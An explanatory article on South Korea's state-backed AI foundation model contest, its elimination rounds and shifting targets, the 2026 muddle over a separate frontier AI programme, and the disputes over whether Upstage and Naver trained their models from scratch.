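# South Korea's national AI foundation model project and why it faltered in 2026

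## What is the project, and how was it meant to work?

The Independent AI Foundation Model Project is a contest in which South Korean companies build large AI models with state support, and the government eliminates teams at intervals until two remain. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched it in June 2025 and asked for models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. English-language newspapers also call it the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, and Koreans shorten its Korean name to "Dokpamo". Of the five teams that started, only LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing in December 2026. The ministry expects to name the two winners in February 2027. In March 2027, it plans to begin a separate programme for top-tier models with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty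 over sovereign model project* (2026). Outside experts now question whether the country should pay for both.

### Some terms

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026) defined a foundation model as a large AI system that a developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. What a model learns is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the outputs improve. The larger Korean models have hundreds of billions of them. A developer who trains "from scratch" starts with random weights. It is cheaper to start with another developer's finished weights and continue training.

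Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The two that matter here are Nvidia's H100 and its newer, faster B200. How many GPUs a team has, and for how long, limits how large a model it can train and how many experiments can fail along the way.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell access instead. Open-weight models can still be hard to run. LG AI Research published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, but the model has 750 billion parameters and needs several high-end GPUs, according to 이's Newspim article *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*.

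Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The worry is that a government office, army or bank that relies on a foreign model could lose access to its data, stop receiving updates or face a sudden price rise. Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* listed these risks in June 2026, just after the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Korean project had begun a year earlier. The newspaper reported that a ministry official recalled some people being sceptical at the start because good foreign models were already available.

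### The 2025 call for applications

The ministry took applications from 20 June to 21 July 2025. It ran the call with three public agencies: the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), the National Information Society Agency (NIA) and IITP, a research-funding institute. NIPA has since done much of the practical work of the evaluations. In January 2026, for example, ZDNet Korea reported that NIPA, at the ministry's request, had asked the teams to keep their test websites open to the judges for two extra days. NIA manages the training data that the teams share.

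Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* set out the terms. The ministry would choose up to five teams. Companies could apply in consortia and had to include university students. The ministry set the performance goal and let each team propose how to reach it. To help the results spread, the ministry favoured open-source models, asked applicants to explain what they would contribute to public services and the economy, and based its share of the costs partly on how openly a team would release its work. Language models had to handle Korean and English, with images, audio and video to follow.

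The teams would be evaluated every six months. The call said the evaluation would include a contest judged by experts and the public, benchmark tests (including tests of Korean and of safety), and a count of the models other developers had built on each team's work, but it didn't specify how much weight each part would carry. When the ministry announced the winning applicants, it still hadn't settled on a method for the first evaluation and planned to agree on one with the teams.

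On 4 August 2025 it named five. The applicants it turned down included the internet company Kakao, the telecoms operator KT, the university KAIST and a startup called Motif Technologies, which returns later in the story. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) described the five teams and their plans:

- LG AI Research, with other LG companies and the chipmaker FuriosaAI, wanted a high-performance model that combined general ability with specialist skills.
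- SK Telecom, the mobile operator, brought in the games developer Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions. It proposed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for the general public and for industry.
- Upstage, a startup with a language model called Solar, led a group of smaller AI firms.
- Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's main web portal, planned an "omni" model, a single system for text, images and sound.
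- NC AI, from the games company NCSoft, worked with Lotte Innovate and several universities on a model of 200 billion parameters.

All five teams promised to train from scratch and to let other companies use their models commercially. The ministry cited both promises as reasons for choosing them. LG's team aimed to exceed the official target and reach more than 100 percent of the performance of the world's best models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

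### What the state provided

The support was worth about 200 billion won and came as GPUs, data and help with hiring. The call had offered each team 500 GPUs at first and more than 1,000 later, depending on the evaluations. Only three of the five teams, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, drew on the first allocation. Each could have 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, so the ministry was evidently counting one B200 as two H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud could not receive GPU support until the second half of 2026, because they had won a separate tender to lease the state the GPUs on which the other three teams trained.

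The ministry set aside 10 billion won for joint data purchases, including material held by the National Archives and Statistics Korea, and another 20 billion won for broadcast video. Each team also got 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, slightly less than the 3 to 5 billion a year mentioned in the call. A later purchase suggests what kind of data the teams wanted. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트」 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 공고문(재공고)* (2026), a notice from April, the ministry and its agencies asked suppliers for at least 135,000 questions from professional licensing exams, such as those for accountants and engineers, and at least 20,000 harder ones from olympiads and aptitude tests. Every question needed a step-by-step solution and an explanation of why the wrong options were wrong. The buyers would not accept material written by a generative model. The budget for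 the purchase was 2.35 billion won.

The hiring support, which only Upstage asked for, matched what a team spent on leading researchers recruited from abroad, up to 2 billion won a year. It was to continue through 2027 even for eliminated teams, so that the researchers would not leave after the first bad result.

The government did not guarantee this support. Under the application guidelines, it "can be adjusted, and may be suspended, depending on the government's budget situation". Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung quoted that clause in October 2026 when reporters asked about the confusion among the companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Under the April data notice, the agencies could similarly cut an agreed sum by roughly a quarter if budgets or policy changed. Such terms are common in publicly funded work, but this contest also asked companies to commit staff and money for two years.

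### Why a contest

Ryu attributes the format to the state having very little computing power to share. At the same October briefing, he said that Korea had been severely short of GPUs a year earlier and that few companies were trying to build their own models. He was answering critics who thought the government had designed the project badly, so his explanation is partly a defence after the fact. The planning papers of early 2025 support his account of the shortage.

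In February 2025, the National AI Committee judged in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) that Korea had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models. It put Korean models more than a year behind American ones, and behind European ones as well. Two months later, several ministries jointly published a follow-up plan, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, 2025). The plan set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 advanced GPUs for the project, which officials then called "World Best LLM", or WBL. Other stopgap measures added fewer than 1,800 GPUs for all other users in the country. A purchase of 10,000 more, for 1.46 trillion won, was due by the end of the year.

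Choosing a few applicants and then cutting their number was a way to give each team enough GPUs to train a big model. With two thousand GPUs, five teams would get 400 each, already below the 500 that the call offered as a starting point, and ten teams would get 200 each. Each supported team's share grew from 512 B200s in the first round to 768 in the second and about 1,000 in the third. The cuts explain only part of that increase, because the ministry had planned from the start to move from rented GPUs to its own once the big purchase came through.

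### The 95 percent target

The call set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of global AI models released within the past six months. In Segye Ilbo's Korean wording, the comparison is with the top models from that period. Many news reports leave out the six-month limit, without which a team could spend two years working towards the best model of mid-2025. The limit keeps the comparison to recent models, so the target rises whenever a foreign company releases a better one.

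In symbols, let $B(t)$ be the best score of any model released in the six months before date $t$. A team whose model scores $S(t)$ meets the target if

$$S(t) \ge 0.95 \times B(t).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model scores 60 when a round begins. The target is 95 percent of that, or 57. A team reaches exactly 57 after six months, but by then a new model has scored 72. The target is now 68.4, and the team has 79 percent of the best score. A team must improve by the same factor as the leading companies to hold its percentage, and to catch up it must improve faster than they do with far fewer GPUs.

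A second difficulty is that a percentage of "performance" means little until someone picks the test. If the best model scores 98 on an easy test, a model with 93.1 passes, and a dozen developers may manage that, but the same two models can be far apart on a new and difficult test. The choice of tests therefore determines how hard the target is, and good tests go out of date as models improve. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, described this happening in August 2026, saying that developers around the world had turned sharply towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding while the second evaluation was under way. In iNews24, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) quotes him as promising to work out a "moving target" for the third round with the companies. At the same meeting, Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who heads the ministry, wondered whether rules drawn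 up a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months.

Ryu maintains that the ministry had described the project as a game with a moving target from the beginning. He told the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, that the ministry had already changed the criteria once, when it added ordinary users to the judges in the second round. The wording of the call supports him on the performance level, but it is less clear that companies applying in 2025 expected the method of judging to change too. Ryu seems to have seen this problem, because he wants each company to sign a statement that it has understood the third-round criteria once they are final. On 24 November, about two months before the end of development, the ministry had still not confirmed whether the judges would see the names of the companies and models, according to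 이 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수*.

### The timetable

The August 2025 plan called for four teams in the first half of 2026, three in the second half and two in 2027, with one team eliminated at each evaluation. That implied a final choice around the end of 2026. Some reports gave a later date because the project, including support for the winners, was to run until mid-2027. In January 2026 NIPA said the last two teams would be chosen in December, and its president, Park Yun-kyu, denied that the schedule had been moved up, as ZDNet Korea's *5곳 중 단 2곳 생존…국가대표 AI 최종 결과, 연말에 나온다* reported.

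The ministry moved the first evaluation from December 2025 to January because some teams could not get the GPUs leased from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud to run at full performance, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry then removed two teams instead of one: Naver Cloud, which it disqualified over the originality of its model, and NC AI.

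That left three teams in a round designed for four, so the ministry advertised the empty place. Naver, NC AI, Kakao and KT all declined to apply. In February the ministry chose Motif Technologies, one of the applicants it had rejected the previous summer, as DigitalToday's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project* reported. Motif started a month after the others and got an extra month at the end, which pushed the second evaluation into August and the final choice from December 2026 to February 2027. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif by a narrow margin, leaving the three teams that had survived the first round. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 '3파전'* put the total GPU support for the next stage at 120 billion won.

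The dates for the third round below follow the schedule that the ministry gave in October 2026.

| Stage | Development | Result | Teams entering | Teams removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | August to December 2025 | Mid-January 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI | Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| Round 2 | January to June 2026 (Motif: February to July) | 18 August 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif Technologies | Motif Technologies |
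| Round 3 | September 2026 to end of January 2027 | Expected mid-February 2027 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | One team, still to be decided |
| Further support | After the third evaluation | No further cut planned | The two winners | None |

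## What happened in September 2026?

In the last days of September 2026, soon after the third round began, Korean newspapers reported that the ministry might cancel the rest of the contest. The ministry said it had made no such decision. Its officials then gave conflicting accounts of how the contest and the frontier programme would fit together, but by 6 October the ministry had promised to finish the contest and run the programme alongside it. The ministry had had doubts about the contest since April.

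### From Mythos to the budget proposal

That month Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which Korean officials have since used as their standard example of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Segye Ilbo described a "Mythos shock" and government fears that Korea would miss its chance as such models changed cybersecurity, research and defence.

Ryu says the release made the ministry ask whether to keep the project on its existing path. According to ZDNet Korea, he told reporters that the ministry consulted companies and experts from April to mid-June. Korea JoongAng Daily described a smaller set of discussions, held in May and June with about ten experts from major AI companies. The ministry asked whether Korea should aim for a mid-tier model or one that could compete with the world's best, and whether competing companies could close the gap with the world's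 best if each got more GPUs. The experts reportedly agreed that they could not, and that Korea needed to pool its resources and invest on an entirely different scale. In The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), Ryu recalled that the teams already in the contest said the same about competing at the frontier.

Ryu gave this account months later, while defending the plan that grew out of the consultation. AI companies also have an interest in urging a government to spend more on AI. But pooling everything in one effort would leave most of them without a state-backed model of their own, so their advice wasn't purely self-serving.

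Bae made the idea public on 20 July, at a press conference marking his first year in office. Reporters asked him about Kimi K3, a frontier-class open model that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had recently released. He said he envied China its startups, but that the developers of such models might close them once they had served their purpose, and users could then face prices twenty or a hundred times higher. The government was therefore discussing two tracks, according to OhmyNews' *배경훈 "중국 AI 기술 부럽지만... K-AI 모델 생존 위한 선택"*. The existing project would supply models for industry and public services, and a new effort would aim to build a top-tier model. Bae estimated that the GPUs for the new effort would cost about 3.5 trillion won, but said that this was not yet confirmed policy and that he was still trying to persuade other ministries.

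At the same press conference, Bae said the project's original purpose was to make models that companies and public bodies could actually use. The 2025 call included that aim, but it also set the 95 percent target. Bae now assigned the goal of matching the best models mainly to the other track. Two months later, newspapers reported that the contest was in trouble.

On 18 August Ryu announced that the ministry had eliminated Motif in the second round despite its strong showing on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). He also said that the ministry was working with other ministries on a support system that would go beyond the existing method. He cited fiercer global competition and signs that major countries were starting to treat AI models as national security assets, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).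 Korea JoongAng Daily summed up the promise as a "complete overhaul". The ministry said the same day that the third evaluation, for the three remaining teams, would still go ahead on schedule.

Nine days later, Bae questioned whether the contest's rules still suited the field and said the ministry would also review how it concentrated its investment, according to iNews24.

On 1 September, the cabinet approved the budget proposal for 2027. It included 4.7 trillion won for frontier-class AI, a new item that the state would provide as equity instead of grants, 김 reported for Newspim in *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*. That is roughly forty times the cost of six months of GPUs for the three remaining teams. The government was looking at ways to link the new programme to the foundation model project after the third evaluation, according to 서's *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (2026).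 *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that officials confirmed the sum a week later but said they had not yet decided the details.

The third round began that month, and the teams started five months of work under the old terms. Meanwhile, the budget proposal allocated far more money to a programme that did not yet have rules.

### 28 to 30 September

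On Monday 28 September a ministry official said that the project had produced results, but that because of Mythos, people in government now wanted to find another way to improve Korean models. The ministry was considering having several developers build one frontier model together through a special purpose company, one set up for a single undertaking. A government official expected the companies in the contest to take part and said that newcomers could try too. Seoul Shinmun reported these remarks and expected the third evaluation to go ahead, after which the ministry would merge the project into the frontier programme.

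Other reports said the ministry was reviewing the whole project, including whether to hold the third evaluation at all, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. ZDNet Korea described speculation that the ministry would stop the third round and switch to a special purpose company. Neither outlet attributed the idea of cancelling the round to a named official.

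The ministry responded in writing the same day. It said it fully recognised the need to concentrate funding on top-tier models but had not decided whether to end the project or to set up a special purpose company. The ministry therefore denied having made a decision, but not that it was considering one.

On Tuesday an official told ZDNet Korea more firmly by telephone that the project would of course continue as planned, and asked how the ministry could simply drop something it was in the middle of doing. The official could not say whether the contest's winners would move on to the frontier programme or have to apply separately, because the ministry hadn't decided. The special purpose company and the method for the third evaluation were also still under review.

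The first newspaper's article left the link between the two programmes undecided, but an official gave Seoul Shinmun a more definite answer the same day (조 and 민, 2026). The official said that once the ministry had chosen two of the three teams, the project would turn into a "frontier AI project" in which everyone would take part. The official called this a relay race, not a halt.

Bae answered the speculation himself that night in a Facebook post titled "Korea's Dokpamo continues", which iNews24 dates to 30 September. He wrote that the ministry would finish the third round properly and as planned, and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. He expected the gap between countries with and without frontier models to grow much wider. But he also said factories, banks and hospitals often needed something cheaper, faster or more specialised than a giant general model, so he saw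 no reason to choose between the two programmes.

Bae, the minister in charge of the contest, used much of the post to argue for changes. He wrote that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models and that people should take this seriously, iNews24 reported. He said the project should next aim for models that people choose to use at work, instead of a few more points on a benchmark. He also attributed the knockout format to the early shortage of GPUs. Now that more chips were available, he thought the government should focus less on eliminating developers and more on helping more of them grow, including startups and small firms, according to Segye Ilbo. He still promised to complete the third round.

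The government said that AI had changed, and that American and Chinese progress had made the project insufficient on its own. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, objected on Facebook on Wednesday that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote, in The Korea Times' translation.

### The briefing of 2 October and the correction

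On Friday 2 October, Ryu held a briefing in Seoul to settle the matter. He confirmed that the third evaluation would take place and that the ministry would choose two winners. When reporters asked what would happen afterwards, he said the ministry was still considering whether to support the two companies next year as planned or in another way that suited the new circumstances (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

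This mattered because the teams had been competing for that support. The original plan was to give each winner 1,000 GPUs, according to *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026). Officials call this last period of support, which runs until mid-2027, the fourth phase.

Ryu added to the confusion when he described the frontier programme. He said the ministry was redesigning the project into two tracks, one to develop a frontier model and the other to spread existing models through industry. He rejected the word "absorption", preferring to say that the project was evolving or spreading, but he also told reporters that frontier development was completely new. ZDNet Korea reported that journalists kept asking much the same question and the ministry kept answering that the details were under discussion.

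That night the ministry issued a correction. It said it would select the two winners in February 2027 and go ahead with the fourth phase of support as originally planned. It also said the frontier programme was new and separate, and would neither stop nor replace the project. The ministry blamed the confusion on its attempt to explain that the two programmes would not be completely cut off from each other.

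Kim Sun-min, a Rebuilding Korea Party lawmaker on the National Assembly's science committee, doubted that they were separate, saying on the day of the briefing that the government had submitted a plan that combined them. The ministry answered that it had not given the project a separate GPU budget this year and that next year's proposal included the project's personnel costs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The winners' GPUs would therefore presumably have to come from the roughly 29,000 that the state had already bought or was about to receive. The ministry planned to decide how to divide those by the end of the year.

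On 6 October Bae told the National Assembly, during its annual audit of the government, that the project would continue and that the frontier programme was an addition to it (이, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가"*, Newspim). This matched the ministry's correction four days earlier. The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, a Reuters summary of the ministry's plan, also treats the programmes as separate. The table compares the claims of late September with the ministry's position after the audit hearing.

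| Matter | What officials or newspapers said in late September | The ministry's position after 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Third evaluation | Newspapers reported that the ministry might cancel it | It will go ahead, with two winners in February 2027 |
| Support for the winners | Bae wrote that the form of support should change | The fourth phase will go ahead as first planned |
| The project's relation to the frontier programme | An official said the project would turn into it | The frontier programme is separate, though the ministry wants close links |
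| Special purpose company | Officials said they were considering one | Undecided; single companies and consortia may also apply |
| The winners' place in the frontier programme | An official said everyone would take part | No automatic place; the ministry is considering some advantage for them |
| Criteria for the third evaluation | Undecided | Still under discussion with the teams |

The frontier programme was still a proposal. The ministry could not invite applications until the National Assembly voted on the 2027 budget in December.

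### Could anyone have predicted 2026?

Ryu gave the official defence at the October briefing, asking, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" (Korea JoongAng Daily's translation). He said that models had improved exponentially since Mythos and that the gap had widened, so the ministry had to choose between keeping the original target and finding a new response.

Han is right about the direction of events. The contest's designers expected the best models to keep improving, since they made the 95 percent target rise with them. The government also knew from its own assessment in early 2025 that its teams would be trying to catch competitors who were ahead and still improving.

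Statements by Ryu and the ministry make the defence that nobody expected AI to change so quickly harder to sustain, because they show that the ministry was planning for rapid change. ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다"* (2026) reported that on 15 January 2026, three months before Mythos, Ryu said the project had started without all its criteria fully fixed and the ministry had been adjusting its criteria and goals along the way. He said it would keep them flexible because global competition moved so fast. Segye Ilbo's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라”* reported that on 27 August the ministry said it changed the development goals every six months to keep up with the technology.

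The two positions are compatible if Ryu means that officials expected change but underestimated its size. That is plausible, because his example of an adjustment, adding ordinary users to the judges, is small next to a programme worth trillions of won. The plan's weakness was that the ministry could change the goal and the tests, but neither change would help if a team could not reach the new goal with the chips it had. A strategy in Han's sense would have dealt with that possibility from the start.

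Even so, a perfect forecast would have changed less in 2025 than Han's remark suggests. If one team had received all 2,000 GPUs then planned for the project, its cluster would have been a fifth the size of the one the ministry now wants, with older chips. In the passage The Korea Times quoted, Han did not say what the better strategy would have been.

Surprise explains little of what the ministry did after mid-June 2026, because by Ryu's account it had its answer from the companies and experts by then. It still eliminated a team in August and began a third round in September on the old format, and it did not set out how the two programmes would relate until October. Funding explains part of the delay. Bae was still arguing for the money in July, the cabinet approved it only in September, and the Assembly had yet to vote, so the ministry couldn't make firm promises about the frontier programme.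 But it could have told the teams in August that the fourth phase was safe, because that was already the plan and repeating it required no new decision.

Seoul Shinmun mentioned another explanation, that disputes over fairness had helped push the ministry to change course. Motif had come first among the teams on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined benchmark score, but finished last overall. The dates count against this explanation for the frontier programme, because Bae announced the idea a month before Motif was eliminated. It fits the ministry's growing doubts about the knockout format better, because Bae first spoke of rethinking the contest nine days after Motif was cut, and his Facebook post a month later questioned whether teams should be eliminated at all.

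### What the companies said

The participants did not object to a frontier effort, but they worried about the year of work they had already put in. A startup in one of the teams told Segye Ilbo that it was relieved, because it had feared the government would scrap the project halfway through. But it said it had committed a great deal to the project, and that if policy kept shifting, companies alone would bear the risk. Someone at another participating company understood why the government might change course when outside conditions changed so sharply, but said that if support or even the project's survival became unclear, it would be hard to do business relying on the government's word.

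Companies had made similar complaints to Seoul Shinmun before Bae's post, saying they no longer knew how the contest would end or how it would connect to what came next. One person in the industry asked who could join a special purpose company, what the criteria would be, and what role it would leave for technology firms. The newspaper also reported a fear that large companies with capital and infrastructure would dominate such a venture and leave little room for startups.

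An industry official quoted by The Korea Times credited the project with enlarging the pool of Korean AI talent. The official argued that any frontier programme should build on the project because companies had already committed significant resources and produced results. The ministry, however, had said the two were separate. Separation protects the contest from cancellation, but it also means that winning the contest does not guarantee a place in the larger programme. Ryu acknowledged this tension at the October briefing. He wanted to recognise the final two companies' expectations, but also to give outside companies a fair chance and avoid distorting the allocation of resources for the winners' sake.

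These company sources were all anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how widely each view was shared. They had good reason to be careful, since three teams were waiting for the ministry to judge them in February. Companies had already made the same complaint in January, when the ministry advertised the place that Motif later took. They said retroactive rule changes had damaged their trust in the policy, according to ZDNet Korea's *독파모 추가 공모 나선 정부, 기업 반응은?*. One industry source compared the ministry to an organiser who tightens unclear rules in the middle of a match and then sets up the board again when trouble follows.

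On 2 October, reporters asked Ryu about trust and whether the government was trying to avoid responsibility for changing its policy. He denied that it was. He said a government that changes course must be able to show that circumstances gave it good reason, and that it could not dismiss complaints by pointing to the published notice. Yet he responded to the companies' confusion that day by citing the clause in the guidelines about suspending support.

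## What counts as a homegrown model?

In early January 2026, while judges were still conducting the first evaluation, three of the five teams that had promised to train from scratch were accused of borrowing too much from Chinese models. Upstage and SK Telecom stayed in the contest. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, which admitted using a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then held an unplanned extra round.

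### The ministry's definition

The 2025 call accepted only Korean models that their developers had built themselves, from design through pre-training. It excluded derivative models, such as fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Dong-Ilbo's *네이버 탈락시킨 ‘프롬 스크래치’ 잣대··· 기술 효율보다 독자성 택한 과기부* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words or pieces of words, called tokens. Fine-tuning is shorter, additional training that adapts a finished model. The ministry also required that a model raise no licensing problems with other companies' models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*.

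ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that when the ministry announced the first results on 15 January, it defined a homegrown model as one whose developer designs the architecture, builds the data and trains the model from newly initialised (random) weights, without fine-tuning a foreign model. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect.

The ministry also set technical, policy and ethical criteria. A team had to gather and process its own data and use its own training methods. It had to be able to improve the model at any time and control its use in any circumstances, because officials worried that state secrets could leak through a foreign model. It had to respect licences and open its work to public checks.

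The definition still sets no measure of how much of an architecture a team must change. Nearly all language models build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers routinely reuse open-source code. The hardest case is a model with several parts, such as one that handles images. It usually has an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. The encoder has its own weights, and the ministry had not explained whether a team had to train those from scratch as well.

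The day before the results, ZDNet Korea noted that AI researchers generally use "from scratch" to mean that training started from random weights, but that in the policy debate the phrase had come to cover the use of borrowed designs and modules too. Seoul Shinmun reported complaints that the guidelines stated only the principle of carrying out the whole process, without specifying how much of a model had to come from a team's own training.

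### Upstage and the GLM model

On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a 96.8 percent similarity between LayerNorm weights in the two models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. LayerNorm rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a manageable range.

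Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded publicly the next day. According to The Asia Business Daily, he said that the company had trained Solar Open from scratch on the project's GPUs, that the LayerNorm section was only about 0.0004 percent of the model, and that the similarity was a statistical illusion. His percentage is correct, since Solar Open has 48 layers, each with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights, for a total of 393,216 out of 102.6 billion parameters.

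Upstage also opened its training logs, which record how a model's errors fall during training. Errors start lower in a model with copied weights than in one with random weights, so the early part of a log is good evidence of where the weights came from.

Kim faced a second charge, that Upstage had taken another model's source code and altered the licence notice. He replied that the company had published code for running Solar Open and used parts of an open-source code base from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone reuse such code, and Upstage had since corrected the attribution, according to Digital Today. Code for running a finished model doesn't show where the model's weights came from, so this charge was more about attribution and licensing than originality.

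임현우 reports in *토종이냐 혼종이냐…국산 AI 모델 '갑론을박'* that Ko apologised for not checking his claim rigorously. Bae thanked both men and said Korean AI had a bright future.

The designs were similar, though, and Upstage said so. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Upstage Solar Team wrote that it had kept its configuration close to GLM-4.5 and to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of each layer into small networks called experts and use only a few of them for any one token. Solar Open uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always active, so only 12 billion of its 102.6 billion parameters are used per token. The team had 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs and about three months for pre-training, and chose proven designs to reduce the risk of failure.

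It also listed four features that set Solar Open apart. One is a large vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, which lets the model write Korean in fewer tokens. In ordinary Korean answers, each token carries 36 percent more text than in gpt-oss-120b. Another is the use of experts in every layer, although a page earlier the team had credited that choice to gpt-oss-120b.

### Why similar weights can mislead

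Ko had compared the models by cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For two lists $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists so that their size doesn't matter. The score is 1 for proportional lists and 0 for lists at right angles.

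This works badly for LayerNorm weights because developers usually start them all at 1 and most stay positive. Take two unrelated models, and suppose that the LayerNorm weights in each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average product of a weight in one model and its counterpart in the other is about 1 × 1 = 1. The average square of a weight is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01 in both. The cosine similarity is therefore about

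$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

The two lists have nothing in common except that their values are all close to 1, yet their similarity score is 0.99. Identical lists would score 1.00, so unrelated lists like these score only 0.01 lower than exact copies.

Subtracting each list's mean first fixes this, because only the deviations from the mean remain. For unrelated lists, the average product of these deviations is about zero, and so is the similarity, while a copy still scores 1. Statisticians call this the Pearson correlation. With 4,096 weights in a layer, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, positive or negative.

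Ko's company, Sionic AI, later ran this test and withdrew its earlier conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. For comparison, it included Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently, and INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Models compared | Known relation | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
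| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.95 is an average over layers. In the most similar layer, Solar Open and GLM scored 0.99, no higher than either scored against Microsoft's unrelated model. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM, Solar Open's tenth layer should match GLM's tenth layer much better than its thirtieth. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for the rest, so position hardly mattered.

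Sionic AI didn't conclude that this cleared Upstage, because LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to settle its origin either way. The company recommended further checks with two published methods. HuRef uses directions in the weights that stay stable under fine-tuning, and REEF compares how two models represent the same inputs internally. The re-analysis removed the evidence against Upstage, and the training logs were evidence for Kim's account.

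### Naver's borrowed encoder

The next accusation came on 5 January. Someone had compared the image encoders in Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found their weights highly similar. This time both the cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation were high, so Naver couldn't use Upstage's defence.

Naver acknowledged using Chinese open-source material and said it had made a strategic choice to use a proven encoder, for compatibility and efficiency. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which passes signals to the brain, and said it had its own image technology. A representative wanted a clear line between the parts a team must develop independently and parts such as encoders. On 7 January the company added that it could later switch to its own encoder, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

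Naver had partly disclosed the borrowing. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) states that the encoder used the architecture of Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's model for images and text, but its description of the encoder doesn't mention taking over Qwen's weights. The paper also says that Naver kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model to teach it to recognise Korean landmarks and read dense Korean text. The language part was Naver's own and much larger. It had 72 layers and was trained on 6 trillion tokens in the first stage of pre-training alone.

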